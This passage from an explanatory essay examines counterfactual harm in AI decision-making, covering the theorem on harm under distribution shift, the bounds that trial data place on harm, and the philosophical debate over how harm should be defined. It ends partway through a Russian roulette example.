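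Experience of the right environments could teach an agent to distinguish the two hospitals. Suppose both hospitals began to admit only robust patients, and each kind of patient responded to the drugs as before. At the first hospital, everyone would survive on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 2. At the second, 60% would survive on treatment 1 and everyone on treatment 2. An agent that chose well at both hospitals after this change would have to know something it could not learn from the old survival rates. Theorem 4 only requires the system to retrain in one shifted environment, and the data from that environment might not distinguish the two hospitals.

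### Recording the traits that decide the response

Switching to robust patients works because every death on a drug is then caused by that drug. Doctors could get the same information without turning anyone away if they tested each patient for robustness and recorded the result. The table gives the percentage of patients who would survive.

| Hospital and patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
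|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, robust | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| First hospital, not robust | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Second hospital, robust | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Second hospital, not robust | 0 | 100 | 60 |

Half of the patients at each hospital are robust, so the overall survival rates are still 50%, 80% and 80%, but the rates within each group now differ between the hospitals. A system that only maximises survival in each group will give non-robust patients treatment 2 at the first hospital and treatment 1 at the second. It will give robust patients either no treatment or a drug that is harmless to them. Survival rises to 90% at the first hospital and 100% at the second, and the system harms nobody.

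In this example, doctors only need to record robustness, because it determines what would happen under the default. Resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 can stay hidden. Once the context includes robustness, the harm of an action depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, so a factual objective can include that harm.

Recording the cause of death also helps, but less. If a patient dies of an allergic reaction, the drug clearly caused the death. But we still can't tell from the record whether the disease would have killed the patient anyway, as it would have killed half of the allergic patients at the first hospital.

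The theorem can still apply when robustness is recorded. An outcome shift can change any of the equations for the outcome, so after a shift, robust patients might sometimes die of the disease for reasons that nobody records. The two-world argument would then apply within each group. Recording traits protects against shifts that don't change how those traits affect the outcome, and whether a given shift changes those effects is a medical question.

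### The other assumptions

Factual objectives can still lead to harm after a shift if we drop the assumption that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The shifted environments in the proof contain no such factor, and they exist whatever the training data were like. The assumption matters more for the remedy, because hidden common causes can make estimates of harm inaccurate. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), which traces harm along separate causal pathways, also assumes no unmeasured confounding, as well as a correctly specified model, and warns that real settings may violate both assumptions.

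The theorem also concerns one system making one decision. Its proof extends to a sequence of decisions if the whole plan is treated as a single action and the whole course of events as its outcome, but how to define harm at each step is less clear. Richens and colleagues propose a version for reinforcement learning that penalizes harm at each step relative to the default in the current state. The penalty compares only immediate rewards. If a drug relieves symptoms now and causes an illness years later, the illness lowers the total reward, but the penalty for giving the drug doesn't include the extra weight that harm is supposed to have. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures harm at each step, but instead of using a fixed default, it compares an action with another that does worse on average and counts the people who would do better with the second action.

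Harm can also be easier to detect when the same person faces the same decision repeatedly. A person with frequent headaches can take aspirin on some days and nothing on others. If the person's response is stable, the record comes close to showing both potential outcomes, but this comparison is not possible with a fatal disease.

The baseline is harder to choose when other agents are involved, because someone has to decide whether to hold their behaviour fixed. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs whatever Alice did, so her theft counts as harmless unless the calculation holds Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did.

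Even with one agent, changing the default can reverse a judgment about whether an action is harmful. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis that have the same expected utility. Weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would, but at most half worse off than strong antibiotics would. If clinical guidelines change and strong antibiotics replace no treatment as the default, a system still rewarded for leaving patients untreated loses the protection it had when no treatment was the default.

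Finally, the theorem applies only if the score stays fixed while the environment changes and the system retrains. Engineers could instead rewrite the score after the shift, but this helps only if they know something that the outcome data don't show. People who correct a learned reward model may know such things, for instance because they have examined the patients.

### A checklist

The argument behind the guarantee applies to a system if all of the following are true.

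1. The system chooses actions by a score that depends only on context, action and outcome, or on the outcome probabilities of each action taken separately.
2. It leaves the default when an alternative scores well enough.
3. It has at least two alternatives to the default, and none of the three is better than another whatever the outcomes turn out to be. (With one alternative, Theorem 3 still covers a system that maximises the person's own utility, but only in an exact tie.)
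4. Nothing in the recorded context settles what would happen to each person under the default, or the shift could break that link.
5. Nobody can rule out, on grounds other than outcome data, the shifts that change who is harmed while leaving the outcome probabilities alone.
6. After the shift, nobody who knows more than the outcome data show will revise the score.

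## What trial data can reveal about harm

Data from a randomised trial rarely determine how much harm a drug does, but they limit how large or small that harm can be. Other information, such as patients' traits and the treatments they choose for themselves, can narrow those limits, occasionally to a single number.

### One trial result, many possible drugs

Suppose a trial randomly assigns millions of patients to a drug or to no treatment, everybody follows the assignment, and nobody drops out. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of patients, so the trial measures the survival rate with and without the drug almost exactly. But each patient is in only one group, so the drug's effect on any individual stays unknown even after that patient's outcome is known (Dawid and Senn, 2023, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*).

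In the two-treatment example, 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive on either drug. The table shows three ways the outcomes could pair up in a hundred patients.

| Untreated | On the drug | Least harm | Intermediate | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| lives | dies | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| dies | lives | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| dies | dies | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Treatment 1 causes the least harm, and treatment 2 causes an intermediate amount. The drug in the last column saves everyone the disease would have killed but kills 20 of the others. A trial of any of these drugs would find the same two survival rates.

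Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this limit, known as the causal hierarchy theorem. If we picked a structural causal model at random, then with probability 1, even complete data from every possible experiment would leave some counterfactual question open. Complete observational data would likewise leave open some question about the effects of actions. The theorem is usually said to hold "almost always" because exceptions exist but have probability zero.

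The theorem guarantees that some question stays open but doesn't specify which one, so harm could still be known in a particular case. For instance, if everybody dies without treatment, no drug can kill anyone who would have lived without it. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) deals more directly with harm, because it works out which counterfactual probabilities experiments can determine. Experiments can't determine the joint distribution of one person's outcomes under two actions unless we add assumptions.

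### How large or small the harm can be

Let s₀ be the survival rate without treatment, s₁ the survival rate on the drug, and H the share of patients who would live untreated but die on the drug. The other three shares follow from these. The share who live either way is s₀ − H, the share whom the drug saves is s₁ − s₀ + H, and the share who die either way is 1 − s₁ − H. None of the four can be negative, so

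max{0, s₀ − s₁} ≤ H ≤ min{s₀, 1 − s₁}

The upper limit holds because the drug can't kill more people than would have lived without it, or more than die on it. For both treatments, s₀ is 0.5 and s₁ is 0.8, so the harm is between 0 and 0.2. Their true harms are 0 and 0.1, but a trial can't distinguish the two treatments.

These limits are sharp, meaning that every value in the range fits some possible drug. A bigger trial would estimate the limits more precisely without narrowing the range. Testing both drugs in one trial wouldn't help either, because any pairing of outcomes under treatment 1 with outcomes under no treatment is compatible with any such pairing for treatment 2.

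When there are only two possible outcomes, the lower limit is above zero only if the drug reduces survival. With more outcomes, a trial can sometimes prove that a treatment leaves some people worse off even though its average is no lower. In a tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud, one-sixth of untreated patients die and the rest still have latent disease, whereas five-sixths of those on weak antibiotics develop drug-resistant tuberculosis, which is worse than latent disease but better than death. At most one-sixth of all patients can have resistant disease instead of dying, so at least four-sixths must have it instead of latent disease. Weak antibiotics therefore leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

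### Assumptions about the pairing

Monotonicity is the assumption that a drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Under this assumption, the range narrows to a single value, H = 0, and the share of patients who benefit is s₁ − s₀. The assumption is right for treatment 1 but wrong for treatment 2.

A trial can refute monotonicity by finding lower survival on the drug, either overall or in some group of patients. It can confirm monotonicity only if nobody survives untreated or everybody survives on the drug. Otherwise, the upper limit on H is above zero, so a drug that harms some patients could have produced the same data. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which ranks possible experiments by how much they would narrow the range of values a quantity like H could take, lists the share harmed as an assumption rather than an experiment because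 "No trial can measure it".

If we think outcomes involve real chance, we can make a weaker assumption. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies models in which a patient's outcome can remain uncertain even when every cause is fixed. Under its assumption of stochastic monotonicity, the drug never lowers any patient's chance of survival, but the probability of harm can still be above zero. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of living untreated and an 80% chance on the drug, and the two outcomes are independent. The probability that a patient would live untreated and die on the drug is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

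Treatment 2, which kills allergic people, also has a harm of 0.1. So even if we somehow learned that a drug's harm was 0.1, we wouldn't know whether it was poisoning a particular group or improving everyone's odds.

For outcomes measured on a scale, researchers sometimes assume a value for the correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this with a Gaussian copula, a formula that joins two distributions into one. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by 1 point, and outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points in both cases. The paper's formula then gives the following shares of people the treatment makes worse off.

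| Assumed correlation | Share worse off |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

The data fit every row equally well. The paper accordingly recommends that researchers try a range of correlations instead of settling on one.

### Splitting patients by recorded traits

Trial data are more informative when they include traits that predict the outcome. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) applies the limits on H separately to each group of people with the same recorded traits, then averages them. He proves that this gives the narrowest range the data allow without further assumptions. The range shrinks to a single value only if, in almost every group that the change affects, the outcome is certain under one of the two actions.

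The two-treatment example shows how good the predictors must be. Suppose doctors have a test for robustness, the trait that decides whether a patient would survive untreated. The test is equally accurate for robust and non-robust patients, and its errors are independent of how patients respond to the drugs. Kallus's method then gives these ranges for the harm.

| Accuracy of the test | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
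|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 80% | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 90% | 0 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 95% | 0 to 0.035 | 0.075 to 0.125 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 |

A test that is right 80% of the time does not narrow the range for treatment 2. At 90% accuracy, the data prove that treatment 2 harms some patients, because 90% of those who test positive would survive untreated and only 80% survive on the drug. The ranges for the two drugs still overlap at 90% accuracy but separate at 95%.

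Kallus ran a simulation with seven recorded traits and varied how well they predicted the outcome. When the traits predicted nothing, the share of people harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. As the traits became more predictive, the range narrowed toward 0.25.

Kallus also reanalysed a large French trial in which unemployed people received standard benefits, public counselling, or private counselling. The outcome was whether they had a job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised employment on average, so a policymaker might well approve it, especially if it saved money. When the analysis ignored people's traits, the lower limit on the share harmed by this switch was zero. When Kallus included traits recorded before the trial, the limit rose above zero, even allowing for sampling error. The same happened for a change from standard benefits to either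 kind of counselling.

So each of these changes would leave some people without a job who would otherwise have found one. Kallus describes the traits as somewhat uninformative, yet they were enough to prove this. The proof doesn't identify the people harmed, but he suggests looking first at the groups whose employment falls on average. The lower limit is the average loss in those groups, counted across the whole population. An analyst who looked only at each group's average effect would therefore have found the same evidence of harm, so the counterfactual analysis adds only the upper limit.

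Later research suggests that such ranges are often too wide to be useful. Sawant and Stensrud, citing several studies from 2024 and 2025, write that when an outcome has more than two possible values, researchers often can't tell whether a treatment helps more people than it harms unless they make strong assumptions that they can't test.

Watson and Beckers narrow the ranges by assuming that no hidden condition makes an outcome certain, and by guessing the minimum uncertainty that must remain. They tested this on census data about whether a university degree raises income, after deleting age from the records to create a hidden common cause. The range for the share of people who would earn a high income only with a degree narrowed from a width of 0.161 to 0.030. But this result relied on the correct minimum, which they knew because they had built the model. They warn that this minimum is optimistic,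 since real hidden causes are probably more complex than a two-way split by age. If researchers guess too high a minimum, the true answer can fall outside the range.

### Adding records of what people chose

Records of ordinary medical practice can mislead because patients who choose a drug differ from those who refuse it. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) shows that this difference becomes useful once researchers also have trial data.

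In a hypothetical example, a trial finds that 49% of men survive on a drug and 21% without it, while the figures for women are 48.9% and 21%. From the trial alone, the share of people who would die on the drug but survive without it could be anywhere from 0 to 21% for either sex. After regulators approve the drug, a survey finds that 70% of both men and women choose to take it. Among men, 70% survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who refuse.

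Of every 1,000 men, 700 would take the drug if left to choose and 300 would refuse. In the survey, 70% of the men who refuse survive, which is 210 of the 300. According to the trial, 210 men in total would survive if nobody took the drug. These must be the same 210, so none of the 700 would survive untreated.

If everyone took the drug, the trial implies that 490 would survive. The 700 men who would choose the drug anyway survive on it at a rate of 70%, so they account for all 490 survivors, and none of the 300 who would refuse it can survive on it. Of those 300, the 210 who live without the drug would therefore die if they took it.

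The same steps for women give a very different result. The table shows both, per thousand people of each sex.

| Group | Drug saves them | Drug kills them | Live either way | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would take it | 490 | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| Men who would refuse it | 0 | 210 | 0 | 90 |
| Women who would take it | 189 | 0 | 0 | 511 |
| Women who would refuse it | 90 | 0 | 210 | 0 |

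The drug harms 21% of men and no women, although men and women looked the same in the trial. Mueller and Pearl explain that people's choices can reflect hidden factors that also affect how they respond to treatment. In this example, the men refuse the drug whenever it would kill them.

A shorter argument shows that the drug must harm some men. If it never hurt anyone, giving it to every man would save at least as many as letting each man decide. But 70% of men survive when they decide for themselves, and only 49% would survive if they all took it. So at least 21% of men would die if they took the drug but survive if they didn't.

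This argument assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that a person responds to the drug in the same way whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it, which Mueller and Pearl call consistency. They also assume perfect compliance in the trial and no bias in either study. They acknowledge that clinicians rarely rely on consistency, because taking part in a trial creates its own fears and expectations, and that trials recruit patients by strict health criteria. If the trial recruited sicker men than those in the survey, a harmless drug could produce the same 21-point gap.

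*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) makes explicit that using the results to treat future patients also requires the relationship between people's natural choices and their responses to stay stable until the new decision. That relationship may change. In the example, rumours of unexpected deaths may have put some people off the drug, and a public warning would change who refuses it.

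The exact answers also depend on unusual survival rates. In each of the four groups, the survival rate under one of the two actions is exactly 0% or 100%, so the outcomes under the two actions can be paired in only one way. Watson and Beckers keep the same trial results but suppose that 40% of those who choose the drug survive and about 47% of those who refuse it do. The range for the harm then narrows only from 0–0.21 to 0–0.16.

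Sometimes the records add nothing. Richens and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. In that case, people who take a drug and people who refuse it respond alike, so splitting patients by choice does not change the range. But if robust patients at the first hospital tended to refuse treatment, their choices would give partial information about who is robust, as the imperfect robustness test does.

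### Recording what people intend to do

Researchers can ask each participant what they would choose before randomising them, so they don't have to match the trial to a separate survey. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) applies this idea to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks between options whose payouts it doesn't know, as a gambler does with slot machines.

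In one example, a casino has two kinds of machine. A gambler's choice between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino has discovered this and sets the payouts accordingly. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

| Gambler | Lights | Gambler's own choice | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | off | machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
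| Sober | blinking | machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | off | machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time. If an inspector assigns gamblers to machines at random, each machine pays out 30% of the time, so the casino appears honest and the choice of machine appears not to matter. A learner that relied on this experiment would win no more than 30% of the time.

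Suppose the learner also records which machine a gambler was about to play. Among gamblers heading for machine 1, that machine pays 15% on average and machine 2 pays 45%. Among those heading for machine 2, the payouts are reversed. The learner should always send people to the machine they didn't choose, which triples their winnings. It doesn't need data on drink or lights, because the intended choice carries enough information about both.

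This experiment directly measures a counterfactual quantity, the payout from machine 2 for people who would have played machine 1, but it doesn't measure harm. A drug trial that recorded patients' intentions would show researchers the survival rates on and off the drug, both for patients who would have taken it and for those who would have refused. They still wouldn't see both outcomes for any single patient, so they could normally only find a range for the share of patients the drug harms.

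Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out which counterfactual distributions experimenters can physically sample, a property they call counterfactual realizability. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the test as whether physical operations can produce samples that preserve how the counterfactuals depend on each other in the same individual. A distribution fails if it requires two versions of one variable in the same individual. Recording an intention and then assigning an action avoids this problem because it requires only one version of the outcome, but harm depends on both the outcome with the drug and the outcome without it.

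Some more elaborate counterfactuals pass the test. For example, if an employer learns an applicant's sex only from the name on a form, an experimenter can change the name without changing the applicant's actual history. The employer's decision then shows how they would have treated the same history under a different name. An experimenter can't similarly make a patient both take a drug and not take it.

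### Penalising the worst case

Richens and colleagues suggest that when the true harm is unknown, a cautious system can penalise the upper bound on the harm instead. The system then never gives a drug that someone who was equally averse to harm and knew the true harm would consider worse than the default.

The system may well refuse drugs that someone with full knowledge would give. Each of the two treatments now scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, where λ is the harm aversion, and no treatment scores 0.5. With a harm aversion of 2, the treatments score 0.4, so the system treats nobody. Someone with full knowledge and the same harm aversion would prefer either treatment to none. Under the system's policy, 30 more patients in every hundred die than would on treatment 1, which harms no one.

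Nor does the penalty help the system choose between drugs, even when their survival rates differ. With survival as the only outcome, a drug's score is

s₁ − λ × min{s₀, 1 − s₁}

which always rises with s₁. Whatever the harm aversion, the system therefore ranks the drugs by survival rate, exactly as it would with no penalty. The same is true within any group that recorded traits define. All the penalty can do is make the system more reluctant to leave the default.

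Additional data and assumptions reduce this loss by lowering the upper limit. Watson and Beckers calculated how much the limit falls in their version of the men's trial, in which the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points. The system would give the drug if its harm aversion were below the value in the last column.

| Information used | Range for the harm | Gives the drug if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
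| Trial only | 0 to 0.21 | 1.33 |
| Trial and records of choices | 0 to 0.16 | 1.75 |
| The same, with stochastic monotonicity | 0 to 0.115 | 2.44 |
| The same, with monotonicity | 0 | no limit |

With a harm aversion of 2, the trial and the records don't justify the drug on their own, but they do if we also assume stochastic monotonicity. For this decision, the system only needs to know that the harm is below 0.14. Data can rule out stochastic monotonicity, for instance if more people survive when they choose for themselves than when everyone takes the drug. The numbers in this example pass that check, but so would the numbers for some drugs that lower certain patients' chances of survival. The decision to treat therefore still depends on medical knowledge from outside the data.

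## The dispute over whether counterfactual harm is the right measure

The theorem shows that certain policies are needlessly harmful under one definition of harm. Philosophers, computer scientists and statisticians have criticized that definition or ones close to it. If they are right, the theorem would matter much less, though its proof may still be valid.

### Cases that trouble the comparative account

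Richens and colleagues base their measure on the counterfactual comparative account, which they call the most widely accepted definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who thinks that the counterexamples to this account seem fatal and that no alternative has become widely accepted. Bradley calls the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions.

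One problem he raises concerns omissions. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the comparative account Batman has harmed him. Most people would say Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues handle this with the default action. If Batman owes Robin nothing, the default is to give nothing, and keeping the clubs does no harm. If Batman were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand the clubs over, and keeping them would be harmful. Beckers and colleagues treat tips the same way. A waiter who gets no tip in the United States can fairly claim to have been harmed, but a waiter in a country where nobody expects tips cannot, even though the causal facts are identical. Both groups therefore accept that a social norm has to come from outside the causal model.

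Pre-emption is a harder problem for the comparative account of harm. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

For such cases, Richens and colleagues define path-specific harm, which counts the effects of an action along chosen causal paths and holds everything else at its actual value. The heart attack killed Batman and also prevented the cannonball from killing him. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed the fact that the cannonball killed nobody, Batman lives. The direct harm of the heart attack is therefore the loss of his whole life, while the total harm is zero because the cannonball would otherwise have killed him.

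The causal model doesn't determine which measure of harm to use, so someone still has to choose. In one example, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1 from him, which stops a better thief, Eve, from stealing both. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Both examples have the same equations, and in both Bob ends up at the middle of three levels of well-being, when without Alice he would have ended up at the lowest. The direct harm is one level and the total harm is zero in each case. Yet people tend to think that Alice harmed Bob only in the first example.

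Richens and colleagues conclude that no single formula is adequate. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths freely lets the modeller tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose. The reply is that statisticians who estimate causal effects along particular paths face the same choice, which is true but doesn't help anyone make it.

The theorem concerns one action with one outcome and uses total harm, so it doesn't need path-specific harm. Pre-emption still matters in the two-drug example, because a drug can kill a patient whom the disease was about to kill.

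### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers and colleagues propose a different definition. An action harms a person if the outcome is worse than a default level of utility, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. They take the meaning of "caused" from Halpern's work on actual causation, which tests whether changing the action changes the outcome, while allowing some other variables to be held at their actual values. This handles Batman's heart attack without requiring a choice of paths, because the outcome only has to change when some set of variables is held fixed.

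In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm relative to one alternative is

max{0, min(d, u′) − u}

where u is the utility of what happened, u′ is the utility of the better outcome, and d is the default utility. The harm of the action is the largest such amount over all the alternatives.

For the two drugs, they take survival as the default. Twenty patients in a hundred die on treatment 1. Sixteen of them would have lived on treatment 2, so giving them treatment 1 caused their deaths. The other four would have died whatever anyone did. Twenty die on treatment 2, and the drug itself kills every one of them, including the ten whom the disease would otherwise have killed. The table compares the two measures. (The 46 for no treatment comes from applying the same method: one drug or the other would have saved all but four of the fifty who die untreated.)

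| Action | Deaths per 100 | Harmed, by Richens and colleagues | Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues think the zero in the first row is a serious flaw, because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. They add that giving no treatment would then be preferable to treatment 2. Under harm-penalised utility, that holds only if harm aversion is above 3.

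They also describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the guideline treatment is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default is no treatment, because the question is what the drug did to the patient, not whether the doctor broke a rule.

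They also object to counting the 16 patients as harmed by treatment 1. The drug didn't hurt those patients but did less for them than treatment 2 would have, and doctors would normally call that less effective, not harmful. Medical statistics on harm also compare a drug with a placebo rather than with the best possible choice for each patient. The placebo comparison seems right for a drug's side effects. Comparison with the best choice is more natural for a doctor who could have found out which drug a patient needed, and Richens and colleagues allow for that.

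The strongest counterexample to the rival definition involves a drowning soldier. His officer could swim out to save him but doesn't, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried to save him, a different sniper would have shot him, so the soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that this other sniper never fired, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, so the officer's inaction counts as an actual cause of his death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, or the shooting would not count as harmful. The rival definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

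Default utilities can also hide a harm. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money through his credit card, and Eve gives him the same amount. If the default is $1, nobody counts as having harmed Bob, because he ends up with $1 and so isn't below it. The default would have to rise with the amount Alice stole for the theft to count in full.

A more practical complaint is that the rival definition requires searching over every alternative and every set of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues agree that this is intractable in the worst case, but expect most real questions about harm to involve few variables. Richens and colleagues point out that even a simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions, so nobody could list them all.

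People can disagree about which alternatives were available. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver. The maker had given the car two options, hitting the fence or hitting the stationary car, and the second would have injured the driver more badly. The driver says the car should have alerted him and that he could have swerved around the obstacle. The maker replies that drivers need 10 seconds to respond and the crash was 8 seconds away. Applying the definition doesn't resolve this, but it makes clear that they disagree about whether an alert was a real option.

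Richens and colleagues write that using actual causation would preclude their theorem. Their proof certainly doesn't work unchanged with that measure. At the second hospital in the earlier example, both drugs would harm 20 patients in a hundred by the rival measure, so neither choice would be worse. But at a hypothetical third hospital, the drugs have swapped properties, so treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 never kills anyone. The survival rates are still 50%, 80% and 80%, but treatment 1 now harms 20 patients and treatment 2 harms 16. An objective based on outcomes ranks the drugs the same way at the first and third hospitals, so at one of them some policy that maximises it gives the drug that does more harm for the same survival. At least in this example, the failure occurs whichever group is right about harm.

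### Harm as a worse average

The statisticians' objection is more fundamental because it applies to any measure that depends on what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Dawid and Senn hold that a doctor should treat if and only if treatment improves the average outcome. Beckers and colleagues report that Sarvet and Stensrud agree and extend the rule to any number of treatments and any utility function. The joint distribution of a patient's potential outcomes can't be observed, so on this view it shouldn't determine decisions.

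Sarvet and Stensrud use their own definition, interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard of care. Both drugs raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither is harmful by this definition, and neither is better than the other.

Theorem 3 depends on measuring harm counterfactually. Judging treatments by the gain in expected utility alone amounts to setting the harm aversion to zero. If we defined strictly harmful actions using interventionist harm instead, an action could be strictly harmful only if an alternative had higher expected utility. A system that maximises the person's own expected utility would never take such an action, in any environment, so Theorem 3 would be false. A system with some other objective could still choose badly, but we could detect the mistake from outcome data.

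There are good arguments for this position. Two regulators who assumed different pairings of the potential outcomes could disagree over the same trial, and no further trial would settle it. Even a known harm of 0.1, as noted earlier, wouldn't show that a drug poisons anyone. And a patient who can't know whether they are allergic has an 80% chance of survival on either drug, so it isn't obvious why they should prefer treatment 1.

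On the other side, people do not usually treat killing one person as balanced by saving another. Beckers and colleagues give the familiar example of a healthy man, Billy, who walks past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ. Killing Billy would save all five, so expected utility appears to recommend it. If the default is that everyone's health stays as it is, harvesting Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

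Billy's case differs from the drug case because everyone knows in advance that Billy is the one who will die, so a factual objective could simply penalise taking his organs. With treatment 2, nobody knows beforehand who is allergic, and even afterwards nobody can tell which of the dead would have recovered without it. Whether it still matters that some of them would have recovered is a moral question. No data can identify those patients, which doesn't show that the moral question is meaningless but is a strong reason not to leave the decision to an algorithm that has guessed who they are.

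### Three tuberculosis treatments that go round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud argue that minimising counterfactual harm can lead to indefensible choices. In a hypothetical example, they rank six tuberculosis outcomes from worst to best and, for illustration, give each a utility equal to its rank.

| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
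| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease resistant to strong antibiotics | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Disease resistant to weak antibiotics | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent disease | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Expected utility | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current one. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, so they help at least half compared with no treatment, and doctors switch to them. Weak antibiotics then help at least half of patients compared with strong ones, because patients who would have had the worst form of resistance get a better outcome, so doctors switch again. Both changes pass the test, but weak antibiotics fail it when compared with no treatment, because they leave between two-thirds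 and five-sixths of patients worse off.

If a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics beat no treatment in 7/12 of patients, weak antibiotics beat strong ones in 7/12, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics in 25/36. This cycle doesn't depend on independence, however. Sawant and Stensrud show that it is strict unless certain combinations of outcomes never occur.

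The argument is sound for the rule they test, but the theorem uses a different rule. They attribute to Richens and colleagues a measure that counts how many people are worse off, whereas the theorem's measure also counts how much worse off each person is. The theorem's measure also compares every action with the same default, while the doctors in the example change the default each time they switch. The next table uses no treatment as the default throughout and assumes independent outcomes.

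| Treatment | Share worse off than untreated | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Strong antibiotics | 42% | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 69% | 0.69 |

Weak antibiotics harm more people than strong ones, but each person harmed loses one unit of utility instead of two, so the average harm is lower. More importantly, every option now has a single number, so ranking the options by that number can't produce a cycle.

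Even a moving default can't produce a cycle of switches if the system weighs harms by size. A system that maximises harm-penalised utility leaves its default only if the gain in expected utility exceeds the harm multiplied by the system's harm aversion. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, so a series of switches can never lead back to the start. In the tuberculosis example, all three treatments have the same expected utility, so a harm-averse system would never switch. It would stay with whichever treatment was standard, which is a drawback, but a different problem from cycling.

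Sawant and Stensrud largely concede the point about size. In the fourth section of their paper, they write that ignoring magnitudes is a drawback of the measure and that the cycle arises because small benefits count as much as large ones. They then try weighting harm more than benefit. With a weight above 2, doctors would keep to no treatment in the first comparison. But the weight applies to the number of people harmed, so small and large harms still count equally, as they note.

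Expected utility avoids the cycle, but it can't identify the best treatment until someone assigns a number to each outcome. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of utilities that both rank the outcomes from death to full cure. Under the first set, strong antibiotics are the best treatment and no treatment is the worst. The second set reverses the whole order of treatments.

The example also illustrates Theorem 3. When the default is no treatment, both antibiotics have the same expected utility as the default but do more harm, regardless of how the outcomes pair up. Both are therefore strictly harmful, but maximising expected utility does not rule them out.

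### Choosing the riskier gun

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) argue against unequal weights using a choice between two games of Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7, so anyone who wants to live should choose the second. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki rework this example in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*.

Suppose a decision-maker gives full credit when someone survives the riskier gun but would have been killed by the safer one, and only half credit in the reverse case. If the two potential outcomes are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

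| Riskier gun | Safer gun | Probability | Credit for choosing the riskier gun | Credit for choosing the safer gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 30/42 | 0 | 0 |
| lives | dies | 5/42 | 1 | 0 |
| dies | lives | 6/42 | 0 | 0.5 |
| dies | dies | 1/42 | 0 | 0 |

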